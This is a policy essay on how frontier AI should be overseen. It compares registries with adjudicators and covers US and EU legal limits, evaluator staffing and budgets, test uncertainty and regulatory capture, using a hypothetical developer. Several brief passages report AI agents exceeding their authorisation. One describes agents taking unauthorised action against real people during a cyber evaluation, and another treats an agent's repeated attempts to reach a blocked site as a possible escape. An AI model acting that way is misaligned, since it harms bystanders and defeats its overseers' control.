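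Companies often use such exceptions. By May 2020, drug manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon's agency, more than four per report. By their trade association's count, the total had passed 10,500 by December 2023. Oregon's officials may publish a trade secret if the public interest requires it. The manufacturers challenged this power in court and lost. Officials had never used it by the time of the ruling. Even the dissenting judge agreed with that part of the decision, because Oregon's law had long contained the same public-interest exception.

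A reporter can ask to see anything a registry stores. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information, and in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) the Supreme Court read that exemption broadly, applying it to sales figures that retailers kept private and had given to the government under an assurance of privacy. Larkfield could sue to block a federal AI registry's decision to release its file, and the reporter could sue if the registry refused to release it. The records exemptions in California, New York and Illinois prevent most such lawsuits over incident reports and internal-use summaries.

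### False entries and immunity

Suppose a registry wrongly lists Larkfield as having filed nothing, and a hospital group cancels its contract. If a federal agency runs the registry, Larkfield can't recover damages for libel, because the statute that lets people sue the federal government for wrongful acts excludes libel and misrepresentation. Federal officials also have immunity for what they say as part of their duties. States protect their agencies to varying degrees. Larkfield might still persuade a court to order a correction.

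Embarrassment alone doesn't entitle the company to a hearing either. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had sent shopkeepers a leaflet of "active shoplifters" that included a man no court had convicted. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation, by itself, did not violate his right to due process. The answer could change if a listing has legal consequences. Under Hadfield and colleagues' 2023 plan, customers couldn't use an unregistered model. A mistaken entry would therefore shut Larkfield out of the market, and the registry would need a procedure for contesting the entry.

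A private registry has no such automatic protection. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit-reporting company had told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt, after an employee confused the contractor with one of its former workers. A jury awarded the contractor $350,000 for defamation, and the Supreme Court let the award stand, partly because a confidential credit report was not a matter of public concern. The safety of a frontier model is plainly a matter of public concern, so a private AI registry would have a better defence than Dun & Bradstreet did, although the litigation might be very expensive.

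Congress can solve this problem by granting immunity. It has done so for BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database of stockbrokers' disciplinary records, and FINRA isn't liable for what it does in good faith in running the database. A legislature that wants a private body to publish information about AI developers could copy that provision. It should also give companies a quick way to correct mistakes, since they could no longer count on a lawsuit.

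### Hearings, juries and fines

Before punishing Larkfield, an adjudicator must tell the company what it is accused of and listen to its answer. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. New York's racing officials once suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but faulted the state for not guaranteeing a prompt hearing afterwards. An AI regulator could probably stop a dangerous model just as quickly if the law guaranteed the developer a hearing soon after.

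The right to a jury trial also limits an agency's power to impose fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after trying the case before one of its own judges. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury because the charge closely resembled the common-law claim of fraud and the penalty was meant to punish him. The Court did not overrule a 1977 case that let an agency fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules, which were not based on a common-law claim.

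A federal AI agency would meet this problem most directly if it fined companies for misleading statements, because telling the public that a risk is low while knowing it isn't closely resembles fraud. A fine for missing a filing deadline is easier to defend, since the common law had no duty to file a safety framework. The jury right that the Court applied covers penalties, but generally not an order to stop using a model or a refusal to permit its release. It may therefore be easier to give a federal agency the power to block a model, which developers fear most, than the power to fine them.

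The federal right to a civil jury doesn't bind the states, so any right to a jury over DIGIT's daily fines in New York would have to come from state law.

### Who reads the law and who can dismiss the readers

For 40 years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they still give weight to an agency's findings of fact.

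Larkfield may say that its model was only an update of one it had already tested. If a federal law covered "new" models without defining the word, the regulator's definition would carry no special authority in court. A registry has the same problem when it decides who must file. Congress can largely avoid this problem by expressly giving officials the power to define a term, as the FRONTIER Act would do for its computing threshold. A court would then ask mainly whether the officials had stayed within that power. State courts follow their own rules on when to defer to regulators.

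The Supreme Court has also changed who controls federal regulators. A 1935 precedent had allowed Congress to stop presidents from dismissing members of certain commissions without good cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, the Court overruled that precedent and upheld the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) says Congress can no longer protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from such dismissals. This rule would almost certainly apply to a new federal AI commission with power to investigate and punish developers, even if its statute set fixed terms of office.

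Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that not every office Congress creates has executive power. His examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports, but neither is likely to help an AI commission. The Court said in *Buckley* that commissioners chosen by Congress could gather and publish information, so Congress might place a pure registry in its own branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and publishes its findings. Another body would have to take enforcement action against companies that didn't file.

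### Private bodies with public powers

The American proposals that rely on private judges face a separate constitutional problem. Congress can ask private experts for help, but it can't give them power over unwilling companies unless a public official has the final say.

Horse racing has shown how much supervision of a private regulator courts may demand. In 2020 Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the law in 2022 because the FTC, which supervised the authority, couldn't rewrite its rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court accepted the new rule-making process but objected that the authority still had too much freedom in investigating and punishing people. Two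 other appeals courts sided with the authority, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth Circuit's ruling and told it to reconsider.

FINRA, the model for Demis Hassabis's plan, has faced a similar legal challenge. It can end a firm's business by expelling it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case.

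The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, drew on both disputes in a 2026 critique of the idea of an "AI FINRA". It argued that a private AI regulator with little government supervision may be unconstitutional, but that each layer of approval and appeal makes it slower and more like the federal agency it was supposed to replace. Oversight of stockbrokers changed in this way. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman compared his agency to a shotgun behind the door, which he hoped never to use. Congress greatly expanded the SEC's control in 1975, and the private body, FINRA, now does much of the daily work under government-approved rules.

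Cato would assign each danger, such as hacking or biological weapons, to a separate private body that answers to the agency already dealing with that danger. These bodies could set technical standards, run tests and audit companies. The agency would make any decision to compel disclosure, fine a developer or block a model, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect.

The division of powers is sensible because it puts public officials in charge once a company can no longer refuse. The network of specialised bodies is less convincing. A frontier model that can help with both hacking and biology would have to satisfy two evaluators, each with its own supervisor, and a loss of control like the one at Larkfield belongs to neither field. Cato itself concedes that companies might seek out the most lenient body.

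A developer can also sue a private evaluator for defamation if the evaluator publishes a false statement of fact that harms the developer's reputation. A developer prominent enough to count as a public figure must also prove that the evaluator knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Opinions get more protection. A Colorado school district sued Moody's, the credit-rating company, for giving its bonds a "negative outlook", and a federal appeals court ruled for Moody's in 1999 because the phrase was too vague to be proven false. An AI evaluator could seek the same protection by writing only that it has "concerns" about a developer, but the public would learn more from a specific statement, such as that the developer skipped a hacking test.

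Some companies try to get around defamation law by suing on other grounds. X Corp. sued two nonprofits over the collection of tweets for research on hate speech, with claims that included breach of contract. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one appeals judge questioned the contract damages and another doubted that the groups could be liable for publishing the truth. AI evaluators often need a developer's permission to test its unreleased models, and the developer can attach conditions. An evaluator should therefore settle its right to publish before testing begins.

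### Why it helps to ask a court for penalties

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has to persuade a court before he can make OpenAI pay anything. This makes him slower than an agency that can issue its own fines, but it avoids several of the objections above. The court provides the hearing, and a jury where the law requires one. A judge interprets the statute from the start, so neither side has to argue about deference to an agency. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois are also elected state officials, so the president can't dismiss them and nobody can object that a private body is using public power.

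Bonta may not need a jury, because California's supreme court held in 2020 that the state constitution gives defendants no right to one when the government seeks civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, the main statute in his case. A federal AI agency could likewise investigate developers itself and then ask a federal court for the fine.

A state can't make an invalid legal duty valid by enforcing it in court. If California had no right to demand a risk assessment from Larkfield, it can't punish the company for failing to provide one, whoever brings the case.

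### What a company risks by filing

A company's own statements are usually admissible as evidence against it. If criminals used Larkfield's model to shut down a hospital, the patients' lawyers would look for such statements in its framework. A promise to test for hacking ability would suggest that Larkfield foresaw the danger and considered the test a reasonable precaution. If it then skipped the test, the patients could argue much more convincingly that it was careless. Reporters may not be able to get a confidential incident report, but people who sue Larkfield can ask a court to make the company hand over its own records of the same event.

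This gives lawyers another reason to keep filings vague. Congress dealt with a similar problem in aviation by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although victims can still gather the underlying facts. New York's section on frameworks and transparency reports contains no such bar.

The state can also punish a false filing. According to the New York State Senate, frontier developers may not mislead people on any material point about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The statute excuses a statement only if it was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so it does not excuse an executive who honestly believed a statement but never checked it.

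Suppose Larkfield's head of safety announces that the company ran every test it promised, relying on an internal dashboard that wrongly shows them all as complete. If the dashboard had always been reliable, she probably has a defence. If an engineer had told her a week earlier that it was broken, she may have believed what she said, but it is hard to call her belief reasonable. The section doesn't specify who has to prove good faith, and a court may have to settle that. The defence also covers only statements. Larkfield still broke its framework by skipping the tests, even if its executives sincerely believed it had run them.

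Opinions such as "the risk is low" are harder to judge, though securities law offers some guidance. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company can mislead investors with a sincere opinion if it leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. A New York court that followed this reasoning might find that Larkfield misled the public if it said "we believe the risk is low" without mentioning that nobody had run the tests.

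### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. Congress could preempt a state registry as easily as a state adjudicator. A federal statute forbidding states to regulate AI development might end California's incident reports, New York's list of developers and Illinois's audits all at once.

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The White House called for preemption of state laws on AI development in a 2026 policy framework. DWT considered the California and New York laws likely targets. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration has to win in court or Congress has to act. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law displacing the states' frontier AI rules.

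A narrowly worded federal law might cancel only state duties written specifically for AI developers. Bonta's suit against OpenAI could then survive, because it relies on laws that apply to every kind of business. A law that overrode all state law "relating to" AI models could threaten his case too. Congress could also replace the state rules with federal filings, which would give companies one set of rules to follow. If it removed the state rules without replacing them, outsiders would lose most of the information about frontier models that companies must disclose.

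### Judicial review in the European Union

The European Commission can investigate a developer under the AI Act and fine it without a jury trial. European courts have long accepted that one authority may do both, as long as judges can fully re-examine the penalty. The developer has roughly two months to sue in the General Court, and can then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. Suing doesn't suspend the Commission's decision, so a developer ordered to withdraw its model would have to do so unless a judge granted a stay. The courts check the Commission's facts and reasoning, but they usually defer to it somewhat on complex technical questions.

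EU judges also apply a different test to compulsory publication. They ask whether a restriction on free expression or the freedom to run a business, both protected by EU law, is proportionate to its purpose, and they don't first have to classify the speech as commercial or political. Amazon challenged a decision that brought it under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, including a duty to publish a searchable library of the advertisements on its site. The General Court ruled against Amazon in November 2025. It accepted that the rules interfered with the company's freedom to run its business, but held that the risks posed by very large platforms justified them.

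## The expertise each kind of body needs

European judges usually defer to the Commission on complex technical questions because they expect its staff to understand the technology better than a court does. How much an oversight body's staff need to understand depends on which oversight steps the body carries out. Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers.

### What staff must know at each step

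Suppose Larkfield reports that its new model failed all 20 hacking tasks it was given, and concludes that the risk from internal use is low. A clerk can confirm that the boxes for tests and results are filled in. Software could do this too, as it mostly does for the EU's chemicals register.

A generalist, such as a lawyer or an experienced civil servant, can compare the report with Larkfield's other filings. If Larkfield promised 50 tasks in its framework and reports only 20, she will notice and can ask why. If the law lets her see the company's records, she can also verify a good deal, since she can find out whether anyone ran a hacking test without understanding the test itself.

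She can't tell whether the 20 tasks were any good. IFP, an American think tank, describes what that judgment requires when it argues for a larger federal testing budget. A model's score depends partly on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and keep notes, so evaluators have to experiment to find the set-up that brings out its full abilities. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a task by brute force, or failed only because the question was flawed.

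Specialists need access to the model to do this work. Nguyen and colleagues point out that outside evaluators now get access at the company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. They propose tying the industry's funding of a new standards body to several years of access, including to models that a company uses only internally. Without access, even an excellent evaluator could only read Larkfield's summary more critically than the generalist did.

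Evaluators also have to keep the model contained while they test it. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that during a routine cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is only partly a technical question. Specialists can estimate how much a model would help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, but they have no special authority on how much of that danger the public should accept in return for a better model. A body that judges frontier AI would therefore need both scientists and politically accountable officials, as the EU has for chemical bans.

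### Why a registry needs experts too

A registry can hire mostly clerks and generalists, but it needs subject expertise to write the form. Clinical trial registries learned how much depends on the wording, and they now define an outcome by five elements. Ying, Vorland and colleagues list these in *Using GPT to Identify Changes in Clinical Trial Outcomes Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* as domain, measurement, metric, aggregation method and time point. For an antidepressant trial, these might be depression, a particular questionnaire, the change in each patient's score, the average across the group, and 12 weeks.

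If a trial registry's form asks only for the domain of the main outcome, researchers can write "depression" and choose the rest after seeing the data. With three questionnaires, two metrics, two ways of combining the scores and three dates, they have 36 possible main outcomes (3 × 2 × 2 × 3), all consistent with what they registered. A clerk can enforce a form that asks for all these details, but writing the form requires someone who knows how trials go wrong.

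An AI registry needs similar detail about Larkfield's 20 hacking tasks. Useful fields would include the model's version, its scaffolding, which safeguards were on, how many attempts it had at each task, and how much computing power it could use. Computing power is easy to overlook, but an agent that fails after an hour's work might succeed after a day's. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a July 2026 warning from the AI Security Institute that lower-budget tests can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model's hacking ability, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If the form doesn't ask about the computing budget, a developer can get a reassuring result by limiting the computing power used in the test.

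Experts also have to revise the form and the rules around it as models change. Ziosi and colleagues list some of the choices California faces: which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Sorting requires technical knowledge because a report that an agent kept trying to reach a blocked website could describe a software bug or an attempted escape, and a clerk would have little idea which reports to pass on first.

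A registry could probably manage with a handful of specialists to revise the reporting form and read the worrying reports, but an adjudicator needs enough to staff every case it opens.

### Staff and budgets

Britain has one of the largest teams of government evaluators. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and access to leading models before their release. DSIT, its parent department, says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute does research and advises ministers, but it has no power to fine a developer or block a model.

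Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government had dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor resigned a few months later.

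IFP puts the centre's real budget for 2026 at about $15 million, including a loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, has a separate bill that would give the centre $20 million a year. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he told a hearing in July that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million.

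The EU AI Office has far more legal power than either body. It has more than 140 staff, including just over 40 in its safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people when enforcement began in August 2026, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

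Besides its money problems, the Office has had trouble filling senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute but still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, months after applications for the adviser's job had closed. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

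Established bodies are much bigger than those that oversee AI. Even the depleted FEC, whose analysts mostly compare filings with fixed rules, has more staff than the whole AI Office. The FDA's drug centre employs several thousand people, including doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists. Its reviewers receive data on individual patients and can rerun a company's analysis. A company pays the FDA more than $4 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data, so three applications bring in more than the American AI centre's annual appropriation. The FDA aims to complete a standard review about ten months after accepting the application, whereas the standards body that Hassabis proposed would have 30 days. An AI regulator wouldn't need thousands of reviewers, because there are far fewer frontier models than drugs, but if it had to rule on each model, it would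 need more than any government now has.

### Competing with the companies for staff

People qualified for this work can earn much more at the companies they would oversee. IFP bases its estimates on a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and notes that senior researchers would need more. In Britain, the AI Security Institute makes most offers between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its August 2026 job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. Nearly half of the top salary is a special allowance for technical skills, added to the normal civil service rate of £74,605.

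OpenAI's employees receive shares worth an average of $1.5 million (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in one quarter of 2026, or $107,000 per employee per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*).

Anthropic's figure overstates the gap in cash pay. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's stock market filing, explains that about $1.1 billion of the total was shares. The remaining $600 million, divided among 5,300 employees, is about $113,000 each for the quarter, or roughly $450,000 a year. That is still more than twice the top ordinary federal salary, although it includes benefits and payroll taxes. It is also an average for all employees, and senior safety researchers presumably earn more than most.

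Governments can attract experts in other ways. The British institute advertises early access to several companies' models, the chance to influence policy, and freedom from the pressure to ship a product. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the July hearing that the American centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", which implies that many will return to industry. Nguyen and colleagues would rather make evaluation a distinct profession, with scholarships in return for public service, stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest.

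### What a test result leaves out

Even a well-staffed body would have trouble judging frontier models because, as Nguyen and colleagues put it, "there is no settled science of frontier assessment". They point out that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions or tasks, saturate. If last year's model scores 97% on a hacking benchmark and this year's scores 98%, the benchmark can't show whether the new model is slightly better or far more dangerous. Somebody has to keep writing harder tasks.

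They also complain that developers and evaluators report results without stating the uncertainty. Larkfield's model failed all 20 hacking tasks, but a model that succeeds at such tasks 14% of the time would still fail 20 in a row about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Larkfield's result therefore can't confidently rule out a success rate of 14%. At that rate, a criminal who made another 20 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that the 20 tasks resemble what criminals do, which is harder to check.

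More testing reduces this kind of uncertainty, but it costs money. The AI Security Institute has published optstop, a tool that keeps testing where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise enough. In July 2026 an international network of government measurement bodies met in Seoul to continue working out best practice.

The third difficulty is that a certificate describes a model on one date. A pill that the FDA approved in March contains the same chemical in June. But Larkfield might by then have fine-tuned its model, connected it to new tools or relaxed a safeguard, any of which could make the March result misleading. The testers could retest the model as it changes, but someone would have to decide which changes are big enough to require it.

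Evaluation also costs more if tests go out of date quickly. IFP assumes that many tests can run for years before they need major updates, so the centre could hire most of its test-builders at the start and later move them to other work. If Nguyen and colleagues are right about saturation, the centre will have to keep building new tests, and $84 million a year may be too little. The British institute's experience supports Nguyen and colleagues, at least for hacking, since its cyber team continuously builds more realistic simulated networks to test models on.

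### Certifying the process

Because of these difficulties, Nguyen and colleagues prefer certifying processes to certifying models, and they would have the standards body call its early evaluations provisional. Larkfield would have to show that it tests every significant update, that its testers can delay a release, and that someone investigates when a deployed model misbehaves. A certificate for those practices would remain useful after Larkfield replaced the model. An auditor could also check many of those practices without being able to build a hacking test.

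But a company can follow a good procedure with bad tests. If Larkfield tests every update on the same 20 outdated tasks, signs off each result and files it on time, the auditor will find the process in order. To notice the problem, the auditor has to know what a current hacking test looks like, so process audits also need the specialists who are in short supply. Nor does a process certificate settle how much risk is too much.

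A dishonest company can fool a process auditor. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants in Europe after a private certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had assessed its quality system. The certifier made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008, but never inspected the company's business records or had an implant tested. In 2010 French officials found that the company had been using cheap industrial silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless they had evidence that something might be wrong.

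Nguyen and colleagues propose continuous monitoring as well as paperwork. That would work much better if the body could also rerun some tests itself, choosing them at random, as ECHA chooses most of the laboratory studies it audits. Twenty specialists couldn't test every version of every model, but a developer that didn't know which tests they would rerun would have reason to report every result carefully.

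### Letting software check the filings

AI models could take over some of the reading. Ying and colleagues tested whether chatbots could find outcomes that researchers had changed between first registering a clinical trial and reporting its results on ClinicalTrials.gov. They developed the chatbots' instructions on 225 randomised trials and measured accuracy on another 150.

The researchers divided the work into 16 small tasks and had three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, do every task. The models first broke each outcome down into its elements, then matched the outcomes in the early entry with those in the final one, and then looked for changes within each matched pair. The researchers took the answer that at least two models gave. Two people then graded the answers independently.

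The chatbots matched outcomes correctly 99.8% of the time. They were less accurate at detecting what had changed, with 94.8% accuracy for the time point and about 87% to 88% for the measurement, the metric and the aggregation method. Of the 1,031 outcomes that researchers had registered in advance, 199 (19%) were missing from the final entries, and 428 of the 1,260 final outcomes (34%) were new.

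The process took about two minutes per trial, while the human graders needed 27 minutes per trial to evaluate the chatbots' answers. At those speeds, software could go through the 2,686 trials for which DeVito and colleagues found results in about 90 hours, and one person would need about 30 working weeks to check its answers. The error rates amount to roughly two or three wrong answers per trial, so an official would need someone to check at least the answers that mattered before accusing a sponsor of switching outcomes. Ying and colleagues recommend using the method to find likely discrepancies for editors and reviewers to investigate.

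The results are preliminary because the two graders hadn't yet settled their disagreements. The graders also read the chatbots' answers without first working out their own, which may have made them more lenient. But the chatbots date from January 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably do better.

A state office could use the same method on frontier AI frameworks. Software could do the generalist's work of checking every filing on the day it arrived. It could flag that Larkfield promised 50 tasks and reported 20, or that it had changed "will test" to "may test" in a new version of its framework. A person could confirm either finding from the documents in a minute.

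The study provides no evidence that a chatbot can judge risk. Its graders could tell whether an outcome had changed by comparing two entries. Experts can't compare two documents to determine whether 20 hacking tasks were hard enough or whether the remaining danger is acceptable, and when they disagree, they have no established answer to check against. AI could still help the specialists, for instance by searching those hundreds of pages of reasoning for suspicious passages, but it couldn't tell from Larkfield's filings alone whether anyone had run the tests.

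Checking filings with AI also creates a conflict of interest when the best models come from the companies that file. An office that checked OpenAI's framework with an OpenAI model would be relying on the company it was supposed to oversee. It could reduce the problem by comparing answers from several developers' models. Larkfield could also run similar software on its own drafts and reword them until the software flagged nothing. Some of those changes would fix real omissions, but others would only make its promises vaguer.

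## How companies and governments capture each kind of body

Relying on a developer's AI to check the developer's filings is one of many ways an oversight body can become open to capture. Economists and political scientists have argued about the others for half a century.

The economist George Stigler started the modern debate about regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that industries usually seek and shape regulation rather than having it forced on them, because the state can do things for companies that they can't do alone, such as keeping out new competitors. In return, politicians get votes and money.

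The public rarely stops these bargains because, as Engstrom (2013) explains, each company has much more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose a rule earns five AI developers $100 million each and costs 100 million customers $10 each. Together the customers lose $1 billion, twice what the developers gain, but no customer would hire a lobbyist to save $10. Engstrom contrasts this account with "cultural" capture, in which an industry gradually persuades officials to think as it does, without offering anyone money or a job.

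People make accusations of capture easily, so *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a stricter test. An accuser should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Clearing one of Larkfield's models would not by itself show that a regulator had been captured, because the model may be safe. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, considers the failure of oversight before BP's 2010 oil spill a fairly clear case, but warns that capture is often complicated to diagnose.

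### Too much information, or too little

Officials can lose control of a decision even when they are determined to resist pressure. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this happens when American agencies write rules. An agency must consider every comment it receives, and the law doesn't limit how long or how technical the comments are. Companies send letters, studies, memos and petitions until the staff can't keep up and groups with less money stop taking part. A company can win without persuading its opponents, because it "need only wear them down". Companies may not intend this, but the effect is much the same if each one adds detail just to protect itself in a later lawsuit.

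A company can also overload a registry with information. Larkfield could publish a 900-page framework that covers every required topic and hide its one important exception on page 612. Wagner traces the problem to the lack of any rule that makes participants filter what they send. Short, specific fields on a form impose such a filter, so a well-designed registry is less exposed than an adjudicator that has to hear every argument.

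So far, AI companies seem to have gained more from withholding information than from supplying too much. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, provides the best evidence. The study, led from the research organisation RAND, drew on 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and civil society. Most were American, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The table shows the channels of influence that the experts raised most often.

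| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would help China win a race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Presenting industry engineers as the only real experts |
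| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Only one expert mentioned companies swamping officials with information. Most feared that companies would get weak rules or none, which is nearly the opposite of Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them doubted that a regulatory barrier would matter much when a training run already costs a billion dollars.

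Most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, and the counts show how many experts mentioned a channel of influence, not how much it changed any policy. Wei and colleagues did the interviews before any American frontier AI law existed, so they learned much more about lobbying over legislation than about pressure on an office that already reads filings or decides cases.

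*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a newer study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, reaches a more alarming conclusion. It counts 249 instances of capture mechanisms and calls the situation an emergency. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* lists lobbying, political donations, jobs for former policymakers, and retaliation against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers. A count of mechanisms doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard because it doesn't show whether policy would have been different without them. But both studies rank influence over how people talk about AI at or near the top, which operates before anyone has chosen between a registry and an adjudicator.

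### Does a registry's lack of discretion protect it?

A registry looks hard to capture because its staff decide so little. A clerk who only checks that a date is filled in can do little to favour a company like Larkfield. The precedents partly support this. The EPA's rulings on new chemicals changed with the administration, while the FEC kept publishing campaign donations after it lost its quorum.

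But somebody has to decide who files, what the form asks, what stays secret and how much money the office gets, and Larkfield can lobby over each of these decisions. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising its computing threshold and widening its exemption for open-source models. Changing one field on the form could be just as useful to Larkfield. If it got "date on which each promised test finished" replaced with "describe your approach to testing", the clerk would still check for blanks, and no official would have to rule in Larkfield's favour.

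Something like this happened to the Toxics Release Inventory in December 2006, when the EPA let many more factories use a short form that names a chemical but doesn't give the amount released. For most chemicals, the EPA raised the limit for using the form from 500 pounds of the chemical in a factory's waste each year to 5,000 pounds, of which the factory could release no more than 2,000. The change did cut paperwork, as the EPA said, so it would be hard to prove capture. But the public lost figures on thousands of pounds of pollution without the EPA making a decision about any particular factory. Congress restored the old limit in 2009.

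Secrecy makes this sort of change harder to notice. Anyone can see answers becoming vaguer in public filings, but only the office and the company can see it when filings are confidential, as incident reports are in California, New York and Illinois. A confidential registry may therefore be easier to capture than an adjudicator that publishes its reasons. A small budget can also weaken a registry without any change to its rules, because if the office can't afford staff to read the filings, nobody will follow up the suspicious ones.

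Tighter rules for officials don't always prevent capture either. An essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, argues that procedural rules discourage capture less directly than people assume, and can make it worse. In the asbestos case, for example, each extra thing the EPA had to prove gave manufacturers another reason to sue. Limiting officials' discretion protects a registry's daily work, but it gives companies more to gain from influencing the few decisions about the registry's design, which can last for years.

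### Staff and standards at an adjudicator

Larkfield can use all these methods on an adjudicator too, and can also try to influence individual rulings. An evaluator who hopes to work for Larkfield at several times her present salary has a reason not to fail its model, although she might also impress the company by being thorough. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study disagreed about how much such job moves already mattered. Several expected them to matter more once there were rules to enforce, and one compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

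Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Applying the same rule to government evaluators could make recruitment harder for governments, which already struggle to hire these people. The "tours of duty" that the White House science director wants also depend on letting them return to AI companies. A registry has fewer staff whom companies would want to hire, but they include the specialist who writes its form.

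An adjudicator also depends more on what companies know. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, which in AI often means the dominant companies. A registry relies on Larkfield for answers, while an adjudicator may also rely on it for access to the model and advice on which tests are reasonable.

An adjudicator that takes advice from companies may set standards that suit them. Suppose it requires every developer to employ 200 safety staff because Larkfield already does. The rule costs Larkfield nothing, but a start-up can't afford it. The rule might also make models safer, which is why this form of capture is hard to prove. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them.

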